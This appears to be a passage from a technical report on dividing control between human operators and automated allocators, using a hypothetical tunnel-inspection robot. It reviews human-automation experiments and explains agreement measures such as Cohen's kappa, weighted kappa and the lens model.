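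In the second experiment, 12 people drove a real robot around part of a university building. They looked for hazard signs and stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims, and marked their finds on a floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the laser, and one office had a weak radio link. Everyone did one run with manual control only, one in which only the operator could switch, and one in which either the operator or the system could, again in balanced order.

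This time the allocator brought no measurable benefit. Average times were 366 seconds with manual control, 328 when only the operator could switch, and 350 when either the operator or the allocator could. Operator switching was significantly faster than manual control, but times with the allocator did not differ significantly from either.

The researchers blame what they call a *conflict for control*. The allocator measured progress towards the middle of each room, so when people moved closer to a sign to read it, or edged around the box, it treated this as poor driving and switched to the robot's own navigation. People then took control back. Many said they generally trusted the allocator but found it intrusive at times.

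The counts fit this explanation. Operators changed control 9.1 times per run when only they could do so. When the allocator could too, it made 3.4 changes per run and operators made 11.7, an increase of 2.6. We would expect about that increase if operators reversed most of the allocator's changes. Runs with more changes by the allocator also took longer (*r* = 0.68), but the allocator may have intervened more often for people who were already struggling.

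The allocator had to wait a couple of seconds between changes, but the conflicts lasted longer. They arose because the allocator was optimising for a goal that the operator had temporarily dropped, so it counted useful inspection as a loss. A longer pause would not have fixed this. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting what the operator intends, explaining each change, and letting the operator and allocator negotiate. The operator could then refuse to hand over control mid-manoeuvre, and the allocator could require a handover in a critical situation. In the tunnels, a button marked "inspecting" might prevent many of these conflicts.

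### Why people hand over the wrong cases

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which software did much better, in a task with a fixed goal and no steering. Online workers classified 100 photographs, with ten possible answers for each. One group could pass any photograph to an image-recognition system. For another group, the researchers calculated what would have happened if the system had passed photographs to the workers.

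| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People may pass photographs to the AI | 74.0% |
| The AI may pass photographs to people | 87.0% |

The AI handed a photograph to a person when its confidence in its best answer was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Only three of the 146 people in that group would have made the pair less accurate than the AI by itself. When people delegated to the AI instead, they were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. They knew the AI's overall accuracy and earned five cents for every correct answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's, so they would have earned more on average by delegating every photograph.

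This design captures every outcome, because the people in the last group classified all 100 photographs and the AI's answers were also available. The drawback is that nobody actually worked under the arrangement. A person who receives only the photographs that are too difficult for the AI may concentrate harder or tire sooner than one who sees the full mixture.

If each photograph had gone to whichever side was right about it, accuracy would have been 89.9%. It follows that the AI was right on about 64% of the photographs that people got wrong, and people were right on about 56% of those that the AI got wrong, so each side could have gained a great deal by delegating well. A person who gave the AI exactly the photographs they would have got wrong themselves would also have reached about 89.9%.

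Fügener and colleagues attribute people's poor delegation to a lack of *metaknowledge*, which means knowing which tasks one can do well. To test this, they asked 453 more people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group received no advice, and a second was advised to pass every photograph they rated below 4 to the AI. For a third group, software passed on those photographs automatically. The share passed on was 13% in the first group and about 34% in the other two, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% without advice to 76.7% with advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation. Neither 76.7% nor 77.5% differs significantly from the 77% the AI achieved alone.

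People were more often right when they gave higher certainty ratings. Among the photographs that the first group kept, people correctly classified 43% of those they rated 1 and 87% of those they rated 4. But among the hard photographs, those that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, people were about as certain of the very hard ones as of the moderately hard ones. Their doubts were therefore a poor guide where help could have made the most difference.

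The advice may also have been flawed because it compared people's certainty with the AI's average accuracy, and photographs that are hard for people may also be hard for the AI. If people with automatic delegation were right on 87% of the photographs they kept, the AI must have been right on only about 59% of the ones it received. This estimate is rough because the 87% comes from a different group. Still, people were right on 68% of the photographs they rated 3, so passing those on may have done little good.

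Fügener and colleagues reject reluctance to use AI as an explanation, because people delegated according to how certain they were and delegated far more once they had a strategy. A later experiment with 289 people makes this less clear. Half of them saw the correct answer and the AI's answer after every photograph, but this made no difference to their accuracy (54% against 53%) or the share of photographs they delegated (12% in both groups). The typical participant delegated one photograph out of 100, although the AI was more than 20 percentage points more accurate than the average participant. Overconfidence, reluctance to use AI or carelessness could explain this. The researchers note that the accuracy of workers on the platform fell during the pandemic.

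The AI's self-knowledge was better. In the main experiment its average confidence was 76.9% and its accuracy was 77%, so its overall calibration was excellent. The researchers then reduced the resolution of the photographs, making the task harder than the one the AI had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 54%, while people alone managed 48%. Passing photographs to people when the AI's confidence was below 50% still raised overall accuracy to 63%. The researchers chose that limit afterwards because it gave the best result, but every limit below 95% gave higher accuracy than the AI or people alone.

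An allocator can therefore assign work better than operators do just by predicting more accurately who will succeed, even if it is no better at the task itself. It can check those predictions against thousands of recorded results. It loses this advantage if its confidence is wrong, as the tunnel machine's was in flooded segments.

### Advice, compulsion and the price of help

Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compared advising people on delegation with forcing them to delegate in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*. Participants, in groups of 20, answered 60 mathematics questions at elementary, high-school and college level. They could pass a question to one of two helpers, a language model or a simulated human as accurate as an average participant, but then had to accept the helper's answer.

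| Group | Correct answers (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| No helpers | 59.3% ± 4.4 |
| Own choice of helper | 58.1% ± 3.1 |
| Software suggests who should answer | 61.4% ± 3.4 |
| Suggestions, with compulsory delegation after an error | 65.2% ± 2.9 |

In the last group, anyone who answered a question wrongly without help had to pass on the next question at that level. The software based its suggestions on an estimate of each participant's accuracy at each level. This estimate started at the average from a pilot study and changed with every unaided answer.

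The results resemble those of Fügener and colleagues, but the evidence is much weaker. The seven-point gap between people's own choices and compulsory delegation is about 1.7 standard errors, and the gap between own choices and suggestions is less than one. When another set of participants could overrule the helper's answer, suggestions made almost no difference to accuracy (61.5% against 61.6%), while compulsory delegation again had the highest accuracy, at 66.3%.

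Better allocation may not explain why accuracy was higher with compulsion. Sending every question to whoever was most accurate on average at that level would have produced about 62% correct answers, and the compulsory group did better than that. People may have been good at keeping the particular questions they could answer. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that compulsion made people more alert. If so, the threat of losing control improved their work more than actually losing control did.

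The scoring also complicates the comparison, because handing off a question lowered the average participant's expected score at all three levels. A correct answer earned 10 points, but using the language model deducted 3 points and using the human helper deducted 7. On college questions, the average person working alone scored 4.4 points per question. The language model was 51% accurate, so using it earned an average of 5.1 − 3 = 2.1 points, less than the 2.5 expected from a random guess among the four options.

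People who kept their questions were therefore not necessarily bad at judging who should answer. Many of them made the right choice in terms of points, and compulsory delegation did not improve accuracy enough to make up for the points it lost. Some participants also objected to delegating questions when they knew the answers. A test of the tunnel allocator that counted only collisions would have the same problem as judging participants on accuracy alone, because it would reward the allocator for using far too much of the operator's time.

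### How much there is to gain

Even a perfect allocator gains little when its choices barely affect accuracy. Bhatt and colleagues measure the potential gain by dividing the accuracy of the best possible allocation by the accuracy of a random one. If everyone is equally good at everything, the ratio is 1, because allocation makes no difference. For their mathematics questions, the ratio is about 62% divided by 57%, or 1.08, based on the average accuracy at each level.

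But a high ratio does not by itself justify an allocator. It can also arise when one party is best at everything, and then the simplest solution is to give that party all the work. A tougher benchmark for the tunnel allocator would be the best single level, used on every segment. If approval costs 7 on average, veto costs 8 and the allocator's choices cost 6.8, the allocator saves only 0.2 compared with using approval on every segment, which needs no software.

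The choice of benchmark matters a great deal for the US Air Force's Autonomous Manager. Frame, Boydstun and Lopez (2019), in *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations*, simulated an analyst and an automated system that shared four surveillance tasks. When the team's average performance fell below a minimum, the manager switched the worst-performing task from one to the other. Otherwise, it checked the analyst's simulated heart rate. If the rate was too high, the manager moved the analyst's worst task to the automation, and if it was too low, it moved the automation's worst task to the analyst.

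Over 10,000 runs, average performance was 50.0% when the analyst did all four tasks, 66.3% with the manager and 66.8% with the best possible division. The report gives the average improvement as about 11%, which does not match the 16-point difference between these averages. The comparison did not include a human deciding how to divide the tasks.

The size of the gain also comes almost entirely from the set-up. The researchers appear to have drawn each party's average performance on each task at random from 0 to 100%. One such draw averages 50, and the larger of two averages 66.7, so any manager that usually finds the better party will gain about 16 points. The simulation does test whether simple rules can find the better party from noisy results, and they could, even when performance changed abruptly during a run. However, the settings the report describes include no delay or mistakes after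 a handover.

More realistic settings gave smaller benefits. When a simulated expert analyst worked with poor automation, the manager left nearly everything to the analyst and did very slightly worse than the analyst alone. When the two were equally skilled, the gain was negligible. These results fit Bhatt and colleagues' argument that allocation helps when the parties differ, and helps most when each is better at different things.

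Frame, Boydstun and colleagues (2019), in *Development of an Autonomous Manager for Dyadic Human-Machine Teams*, moved from simulated analysts to real participants. Each participant did four image-identification tasks at once with a simulated automated partner, and the manager redistributed tasks whenever team performance fell below a threshold. The researchers varied how fast the images changed to measure improvement under several conditions. The abstract does not mention comparing the manager with a human allocator.

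Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2014) studied who should assign the work in factory teams of people and robots. They expected that giving workers part of the authority would produce the best mix of efficiency and willingness to work with robots. On efficiency, an autonomous robot outperformed workers whether it did part or all of the allocation (p < 0.001 in both cases). Software has an advantage in this task because it can find a nearly optimal schedule in seconds, given how long each job takes and which jobs must come first. Fast calculation helps the tunnel allocator less, because it has to estimate its costs.

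A factory also has more to consider than efficiency. Workers may resent losing control of their schedule, which could eventually reduce output, or they may be glad they no longer have to plan it.

### When the calculated choice did not help

The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2010), which used software to calculate which of several robots an operator should attend to next. Although the software allocated attention rather than levels of autonomy, the experiment still tested a calculated allocation against people's own.

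One operator ran a team of simulated robots that had eight minutes to fetch tokens from a building. The score was the number of tokens collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end. The operator had to choose each robot's destination. The robot then found its own route, which the operator could correct. Before a robot could pick up a token, the operator also had to find a named city on a map, a task that stood in for examining camera images.

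People clearly had room to improve. In the first study, 16 people scored best with teams of four to six robots. With eight, they could have left some unused, but they tended to send too many into the building and could not get them all out in time.

The researchers used records of these sessions to simulate the operator and the robots together. They looked for the best order of priorities in each minute, such as whether the operator should help a robot waiting at a token before sending another one in. With 24 possible orders for each of eight minutes, there were about 110 billion plans. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the most successful candidates. The best plan it found gave low priority to sending in more robots during the last three minutes. According to the simulation, following this plan would raise the average score by nearly three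 points.

Twelve new people then managed eight robots in three ways: they chose the next robot themselves, they chose with the recommended robots highlighted on the screen, or the software chose for them. The predicted gain did not appear, and the average score was lowest when the software chose, though the differences were far from significant (p = 0.61).

Two of the simulation's assumptions had failed. The first failed by accident when a computer upgrade made the mouse's scroll wheel more sensitive, so people found cities in 15 seconds instead of 20. This raised scores enough to make the original predictions useless, and the researchers had to update the simulation before they could judge it.

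The second failure came from the automatic selection itself. When the system chose the robot, people spent 1.6 seconds longer on each one than when they chose it themselves, partly because they first had to work out what it was doing. Over 50 interactions, this would take up 80 of a mission's 480 seconds. Once the researchers put the longer times into the simulation, its predictions fitted the results. The disagreement formula assumes that a choice takes the same amount of time whoever makes it, which was not true here.

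Crandall and colleagues conclude that such predictions should guide operators' attention, not dictate it. Their experiment is good evidence that a gain calculated in simulation can vanish when people use the system, but it does not establish that highlighting works better than automatic selection, because it had only 12 participants and found no significant difference. The statistical test also seems to have treated the 36 missions as if 36 different people had done them, since it has 33 residual degrees of freedom. This would make a consistent difference within each person harder to detect.

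The plan was also fitted to an average operator. In the simulation, it was still the best one found when people took half or twice as long to decide which robot to help, but not when the map searches were much faster or slower. Quick and slow operators would need different plans, and using one plan for everyone would lose some of the possible gain.

The extra time per robot may also help explain why the allocator did better in the first experiment of Chiou and colleagues. That allocator changed who was driving a single robot, whose position and goal the operator already knew, while Crandall's software sent the operator to a different robot in a different part of the building. In the tunnels, an allocator that hands over the robot the operator is already watching should add less time than one that moves the operator among six robots.

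### From operators to supervisors

Automated allocation has worked best where the software can identify which cases each side handles well and its measure of success matches what people want. The test with photographs met both conditions. In the test on the real robot, the allocator used the wrong measure of success, and in the test with robot teams, having to adjust to the software's choices cancelled the predicted benefit. An allocator that passes a test in one setting may still fail in another, because even a new computer mouse can change the numbers it bases its choices on.

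None of these experiments compared an allocator with a separate human supervisor. Chiou, Fügener, Bhatt, Crandall and their colleagues all compared software with operators who were also doing the task, as did Paul and colleagues in a flight simulator. Gombolay and colleagues compared software with the workers themselves. The Autonomous Manager was compared with a simulated alternative that made no allocation decisions.

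In some ways, a separate supervisor would probably be harder to outperform than the operator. Part of the benefit of automated switching may come from sparing a busy operator the decision, and a supervisor already does that. The operator's poor metaknowledge also matters less, because the supervisor is judging someone else's ability and can see that an operator has scraped the wall three times that afternoon, even if the operator feels fine. But the supervisor lacks the operator's private knowledge, such as what the morning briefing said about a blocked passage, and may misjudge the machine as badly as the operator does.

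Another difference is that in a trial against supervisors, the operator would have to adjust to someone else's choice of a new level or robot whether a supervisor or an allocator made it. The effects of adjusting would largely cancel out, so such a trial should fit the disagreement formula better than the trials against operators did.

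## What low agreement shows about how people and the system decide

The fewer segments the supervisor and the allocator disagree on, the less it can matter whose choices take effect. Even if they rarely choose the same level, that does not by itself show that they reason in different ways or that one of them reasons badly, because the agreement rate depends partly on arithmetic that has little to do with reasoning.

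### Measuring agreement

Suppose the supervisor and the allocator each choose an autonomy level for each of 100 tunnel segments without seeing the other's choices. Manual control counts as high autonomy for the operator, and approval and veto count as low.

| | Allocator: high | Allocator: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: high | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Supervisor: low | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

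They agree on 40 segments, but some matches would happen even if their choices had nothing to do with each other. Unrelated choices would both be high on 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of segments and both low on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, so chance agreement is 42%. *Cohen's kappa* is a statistic that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance rate. In this case, kappa is (0.40 − 0.42) / 0.58, or about −0.03. With 100 segments, its standard error is about 0.08, so the result is indistinguishable from zero.

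The allocator and the supervisor could rank the segments identically by how much each needs a human driver and still often disagree about autonomy. The allocator gives the operator high autonomy on 30 segments and the supervisor does so on 70, so even with identical rankings they would disagree about 40. With these totals, agreement can't exceed 60% and kappa can't exceed 0.31.

The allocator's stricter threshold for giving the operator control therefore accounts for 40 of the 60 disputed segments. The other 20 are disputed because the segments are ranked differently. Only the allocator chose high autonomy on ten of them, and each of those takes the place of a segment that both would otherwise have chosen, which accounts for the remaining ten.

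Kappa also depends heavily on how common each choice is. Suppose another supervisor and allocator each choose high autonomy on 95 of 100 segments and low on the other five, but never choose low on the same segment. They agree on 90 segments. Chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is −0.05, slightly worse than for the pair that agreed on only 40. A manager who saw only the kappas would think the two pairs were similar, although the earlier pair had six times as many disagreements. The full table of choices is more informative than either kappa or the agreement rate.

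Changing the cut-off for acceptance can make two sets of judgments look more or less alike, depending on the measure, even when the underlying judgments stay the same. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) models two committees whose scores correlate at 0.55 and which accept the same share of proposals. If each accepts half, the second committee rejects 31.5% of what the first accepts. If each accepts only a tenth, it rejects 64.4%. Yet the share of all proposals on which they disagree falls from 31.5% to about 13%, because both reject most proposals. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, falls from 0.37 to 0.28, indicating less agreement.

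Asking people how far they agree with a machine is a poor substitute for measuring their actual agreement. Bass and Pritchett, in *Human-Automated Judgment Learning*, studied people who made judgments alongside an automated judge. There was a trend for the more accurate participants to overestimate how close their judgments were to the machine's. Participants also tended to compromise with the machine over time, so a supervisor who has already seen the allocator's choices may agree with it more than one who hasn't.

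### When the levels have an order

Grouping approval with veto hides a difference that matters. It also treats a supervisor who chooses manual control as equally far from an allocator that chooses approval and one that chooses veto. Here are the same 100 segments with all three levels:

| | Allocator: manual | Allocator: approval | Allocator: veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor: manual | 20 | 50 | 0 |
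| Supervisor: approval | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Supervisor: veto | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Exact agreement is now 35%, and every dispute is between neighbouring levels. *Weighted kappa* takes this into account by giving each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the levels:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

| Penalty for one level apart, two levels apart | Observed average | Expected by chance | Kappa |
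|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 (ordinary kappa) | 0.65 | 0.665 | 0.02 |
| 1, 2 (linear) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| 1, 4 (quadratic) | 0.65 | 1.07 | 0.39 |

The same choices can therefore show almost no agreement beyond chance or a moderate amount, depending on the penalties used. Neither standard set of penalties suits every plant. Approval and veto are next to each other on the scale, but beside a pressurised pipe the difference between them may be more serious than the difference between manual and approval. If the plant can estimate how serious each mismatch would be, those estimates make better penalties than distance on the scale.

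Weighted kappa still counts differences in leniency as disagreement. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), two AI judges scored 3,110 generated images. They gave the same score to 67.4% of the images and came within one point on 96.8%, for a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.685. The second judge gave higher scores on average (1.45 against 1.15), but both ranked the experimental conditions in the same order. Much of the difference in scores was harmless there because the study compared those conditions, but in the tunnels a more generous score could put the robot at a different level.

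### Five causes and their tests

Disagreements have at least five possible causes, and more than one can be at work on the same segment.

| Cause | Example in the tunnels | Test | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different information | Only the supervisor knows that a passage is blocked | Give both the same information | Their choices move together |
| Different weights | Water matters more to the supervisor, and the radio link to the allocator | Change one condition and hold the rest fixed | The change affects one party's choice more |
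| Different goals or error costs | The supervisor worries about pipes, while the allocator minimises delay | Give both the same goal and costs | Their choices move together |
| Different thresholds | Both rate a segment as fairly risky, but only the supervisor insists on manual control | Collect risk ratings as well as levels | The ratings match but the levels don't |
| Inconsistency | The supervisor chooses differently on Monday and Friday | Show the supervisor the same case twice | The two choices differ |

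*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) describes a series of experiments similar to the information test. When the AI was always right, showing people the information behind its recommendations made them agree with it more often. When the AI made mistakes, the same kind of information helped people recognise when it was wrong, and they relied on it less. Sharing information may therefore rightly reduce agreement on some segments, so the test should also record whether the new choices were better.

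Their 2024 experiment, with 180 participants, compared this background information with a one-sentence explanation of each recommendation. Both groups' final decisions agreed with the AI at the same rate, but people with the background information were less likely to over-rely on the AI and better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. Two groups can thus agree with a machine equally often but understand it differently. However, the data for the background-information group came from earlier experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

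**Weights.** A researcher can show the supervisor two versions of a segment that differ only in water depth, then two that differ only in radio quality. If there are records of many past choices, the researcher can instead use a statistical model to estimate how much each condition matters to each party. Those estimates are noisy, so two people with identical weights will still appear to differ slightly.

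*JudgeProfile* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of 19 AI judges. For each judge, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its overall verdicts from 87 attributes. They then simulated 19 judges with identical weights, kept each judge's own perception of the attributes, and fitted the models again. The simulation shows how similar the estimated weights would look if the real weights were the same. For example, if the estimated weights correlated at 0.45 for the real judges and 0.50 for the simulated ones, there would be little evidence that the real judges weight the attributes differently.

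The same test should be used to measure how often supervisors agree with each other. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes in its review of research on judgment that even people with considerable experience of a task differ substantially in how they weigh the same signals. If two supervisors agree with each other on only 45% of segments, the allocator's 40% agreement with one of them is unremarkable.

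**Goals and the harm from errors.** Suppose manual control takes 10 more units of time and attention than veto, but prevents every error the machine would make. Manual control is then worth choosing whenever the probability of a machine error, multiplied by the harm it would cause in the same units, exceeds 10. An allocator that sets this harm at 100 will choose manual control when the risk is above 10%, while a supervisor who sets it at 200 will choose it above 5%. If both estimate the risk on a segment at 7%, they will disagree even though neither is mistaken about the tunnel.

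**Thresholds.** In that example, different costs produced different thresholds. If they still differ after both parties accept the same costs, the cause may be habit or an official rule. Pritchett and Hansman's *Experimental Study of Collision Detection Schema Used by Pilots* (1996) used a flight simulator to examine the thresholds at which people issue a collision alert and begin to avoid another aircraft.

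One way to remove the effect of thresholds is to lower the allocator's threshold until it also gives the operator high autonomy on 70 of the 100 segments. If the two rankings are identical, agreement rises from 40% to 100%. But even if the rankings are unrelated, agreement rises to 58%, because two parties that both usually choose high autonomy will often match by chance. An 18-point rise would therefore not be evidence of a shared ranking. Comparing the ratings directly avoids this problem.

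Showing a supervisor the same segments twice measures their consistency, which gives a baseline for their agreement with anyone else. Suppose the supervisor makes the same choice on 80% of the repeats. This would happen if they departed at random from their usual choice about 11% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80. An allocator that applied the same underlying policy with perfect consistency would then disagree with the supervisor 11% of the time, solely because of the supervisor's inconsistency.

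Random departures can't explain the 60 points of disagreement in the example. They pull agreement on a two-way choice towards 50%, so removing them would lower agreement slightly, from 40% to 37%.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers sometimes appear to disagree with their own past decisions. In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) gave 16 professional controllers simulated traffic and suggestions for keeping aircraft apart. Controllers accepted suggestions more often, and responded faster, when these matched their own way of solving the problem. But in the team's early experiments, controllers believed that the suggestions came from a machine, and they rejected 25% of those that researchers had based on the controllers' own past solutions.

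In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), the same researchers tested three possible explanations: inconsistency, a bias against advice from automation, and a display that made the advice hard to understand. Five experienced Swedish controllers and nine trainees took part.

In the first session, participants solved conflicts without advice. One conflict, between two aircraft on crossing paths, appeared four times, with other traffic shown between repeats so that participants wouldn't recognise it. Their consistency depended on what counted as the same solution. Only three of the 14 consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. But 11 were consistent in whether they steered the first aircraft they moved behind the other one (seven participants) or in front of it (four).

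The agreement rate for the tunnels similarly depends on whether it compares the chosen levels of autonomy or the robot's resulting actions. If a supervisor chooses manual control and an allocator chooses approval, they disagree about the level, but the robot may pass the bracket on the same side either way.

Two weeks later, the participants handled the same traffic with suggestions on the screen, some in their own style and some in a colleague's. The trainees rejected four of the 18 suggestions in their own style (22%, close to the earlier figure) and six of the 18 in a colleague's. That difference is far too small to show that style mattered, and the choice of display did not affect acceptance.

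The test for bias used only the experienced controllers. Westin and colleagues labelled suggestions as coming from either another controller or automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 suggestions, so there was almost no room for acceptance to differ between the labels. In a questionnaire, they rated the suggestions labelled as human slightly safer and more like their own solutions. Two participants also said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with, so an acceptance rate can overstate agreement.

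The researchers concluded that inconsistency could explain the original 25%, but said the earlier study might also have misidentified each controller's style, in which case some of the rejected suggestions weren't the controller's own. The cause remains unknown. Still, if a supervisor would reject a quarter of their own past choices, then rejecting a quarter of the allocator's isn't evidence that the allocator decides differently.

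### The lens model

The *lens model* can separate several of these causes with a single dataset. Psychologists use it to study how people rely on imperfect signs, called *cues*, to judge something they can't observe directly. In *Brunswik's Lens Model*, Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) describe an early application from 1955. Ten clinical psychologists judged the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to an inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's judgments and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

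The *lens model equation* breaks such a correlation into parts. It usually compares a person's judgments with the truth, but it can also compare two judges who have the same cues. Suppose the supervisor and the allocator each rate, from 0 to 100, how much autonomy the operator should have on each segment. A researcher fits one linear regression to each set of ratings, with cues such as water depth, radio quality and the operator's workload. Then:

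*r* = *G* × *R*ₐ × *R*ₛ + *C* × √(1 − *R*ₐ²) × √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

- *r* is the correlation between the allocator's ratings and the supervisor's.
- *R*ₐ is the correlation between the allocator's ratings and the ones its regression predicts. It measures how well the cues, added together with fixed weights, account for the allocator's ratings.
- *R*ₛ is the same measure for the supervisor.
- *G* is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is 1 if both parties weigh the cues in the same proportions.
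- *C* is the correlation between the *residuals*, the parts of the ratings that the regressions miss. It is positive if, for example, both parties respond to a cue that the researcher left out.
- The two square roots give the size of those missed parts.

If *R*ₐ is 0.95, *R*ₛ is 0.70 and *C* is 0, a supervisor and an allocator that weight the cues identically (*G* = 1) will have ratings that correlate at 1 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.67, so their ratings will still look quite different. If the weighting matches only halfway (*G* = 0.5), the correlation falls to about 0.33. Shared residuals can't add much here. Raising *C* from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.11, because the regression leaves so little of the allocator's ratings unexplained.

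However, a correlation of 0.33 doesn't mean that the weights differ, because identical weights would give the same correlation if *R*ₛ were 0.35. The equation is useful because it gives separate values for *G* and *R*ₛ.

A low *R*ₛ can come from inconsistent judgment or from a steady habit that a linear regression can't represent, such as worrying about deep water only when the radio link is weak. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people given identical cues often make different judgments, which lowers *R*ₛ. Having the supervisor rate the same segments twice helps distinguish the two causes. An *R*ₛ of 0.70 means the regression accounts for 0.49 of the variation in the ratings (0.70²). If the two sets of ratings also correlate at 0.49, random inconsistency can explain all the remaining variation. If they correlate at 0.81, about a third of the variation (0.81 − 0.49 = 0.32) is repeatable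 but missing from the regression.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how often this happens. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* reports that linear models tend to fit human judgments well and more complicated patterns usually add little. Yoon, He and Bolton found an exception in *A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis*, when they reanalysed data from six engineering students who had estimated the risk that two aircraft would come too close. A neural network captured the students' judgments better than a linear regression did, but the regression modelled the actual risk better. With only 45 judgments per student, a flexible network may have fitted some noise. The lens model equation also no longer holds when a network replaces the regressions.

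*G* is also easy to misinterpret, because cues often vary together. Suppose the allocator rates segments only by water depth and the supervisor only by wheel slip. If depth and slip correlate at 0.8, *G* is also 0.8, even though the allocator and supervisor share no cues. Their ratings of segments that are dry but slippery, or wet but firm, would show that they use different cues. The equation also doesn't detect differences in threshold, because adding 20 points to all the supervisor's ratings changes none of its terms, so the average ratings have to be compared separately.

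*Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (Bisantz and Pritchett, 2003) reanalysed an experiment on detecting aircraft collisions. It used the *n-system* version of the method, which can handle more than two judges, to compare people's judgments with those of several algorithms that an alerting system might use.

The reanalysis found the same main effects as the original analysis, which used standard comparisons between experimental conditions. It also gave more insight into which information people relied on and how the displays affected their judgments, and it identified which attributes of those judgments resembled the algorithms'. This is more useful to a designer than an agreement rate, because a new display might help if people and an algorithm use different information, but it won't resolve a difference in how early they raise the alarm.

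In *Human-Automated Judge Learning*, Bass and Pritchett found that telling people how an automated judge weighs its evidence affected both how much they conflicted with it and how much they compromised. A supervisor's agreement with the allocator may therefore change after a similar briefing, even if the allocator's choices stay the same.

### Reasonable deciders with different categories

Two deciders can disagree often even if both make the best possible use of what they know. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a human and a machine that observe different features of a case. Each has to treat all cases that look identical to it the same way, and a group of such cases is called a *category*.

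The example has 16 equally likely cases arranged in a grid. The human can see only a case's row, and the machine can see only its column. The number in each cell is the correct action, and the loss from a wrong action is the square of the error.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Human's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
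| Row 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Machine's choice | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 | |

The human and the machine each choose the average of the correct actions in their own category, which gives the lowest expected loss. In row 1, column 3, the human chooses 12 and the machine 40, and the machine is right. In row 3, column 4, the human chooses 40 and the machine 10, and the human is right. Neither could do better with the information it has, and their average losses are almost equal, at 204 for the human and 202 for the machine.

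The example becomes an allocation problem if any number above 20 means the operator should have high autonomy. The human then chooses high autonomy throughout row 3, and the machine chooses it throughout column 3. They agree on 10 of the 16 cases, the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. Yet each is right in 13 cases, or 81%. In all six disagreements, the one that chose high autonomy is right, so a rule that gives the operator high autonomy whenever either one chooses it would be right every time. The second decider is useful here because the two disagree.

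Greenwood and colleagues then let the human decide who handles each row. The human keeps row 3 and hands the others to the machine, which reduces the average loss to 54.5. A machine designed only for the rows it will receive chooses 5.33, 2.67, 40 and 0 in the four columns, and the team's average loss falls to 5.3. Yet the average squared difference between the machine's choices and the human's across all 16 cases rises from 296 to 461. Adjusting the machine to agree with the human more often would have missed this improvement.

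The model assumes that the human knows, for every row, whether the machine would do better. Real supervisors often don't know this, and they also make mistakes. The example therefore shows that frequent disagreement can occur without poor judgment, but not that this is so in any particular plant. The information test would help to find out, because the human and the machine in the example would agree on all 16 cases if both could see the row and the column.

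Low agreement limits how accurate two deciders can be on average. When one of two options is right, exactly one decider is right in each disagreement, so their average accuracy can't exceed (1 + agreement) / 2. In the 16-case example, agreement of 62.5% gives a limit of 81%, which both deciders reach. The supervisor and the allocator agree on 40% of segments, so their limit is 70%, and at least one of them must be wrong on 30 or more of the 100 segments.

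The agreement rate doesn't show whether the allocator or the supervisor is right when they disagree. If both are right on 30 of the 40 segments where they agree, the allocator could be right on 90 segments overall and the supervisor on 30, or the reverse, and the table of choices would look the same. The table also doesn't show whether they disagreed because the allocator never received a briefing, because the supervisor is more concerned about damaged pipes, or because the supervisor was choosing carelessly at the end of a shift.

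## What a weak correlation in trust shows

A researcher can compare the levels that the supervisor and the allocator choose, and also how much each trusts the operators. Suppose the supervisor rates 20 tunnel operators, and the ratings correlate at only 0.40 with the allocator's machine trust in the same people. Noisy ratings could produce this figure even if the supervisor's and the allocator's assessments were fairly similar, so it doesn't establish that the two judge people differently.

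### Three correlations

Studies of trust and automation report several correlations that are easy to confuse.

| Correlation between | A high value suggests | A low value does not show |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's trust in the operators and the allocator's machine trust in them | They rank the operators in a similar order | Which of them is right, or that they would choose different levels |
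| People's trust in the allocator and its actual reliability | Trust rises and falls with the quality of the allocations | That the allocations are poor |
| People's trust in the allocator and their reliance on it | Trust ratings help to predict who will override it | That trust has no effect on behaviour |

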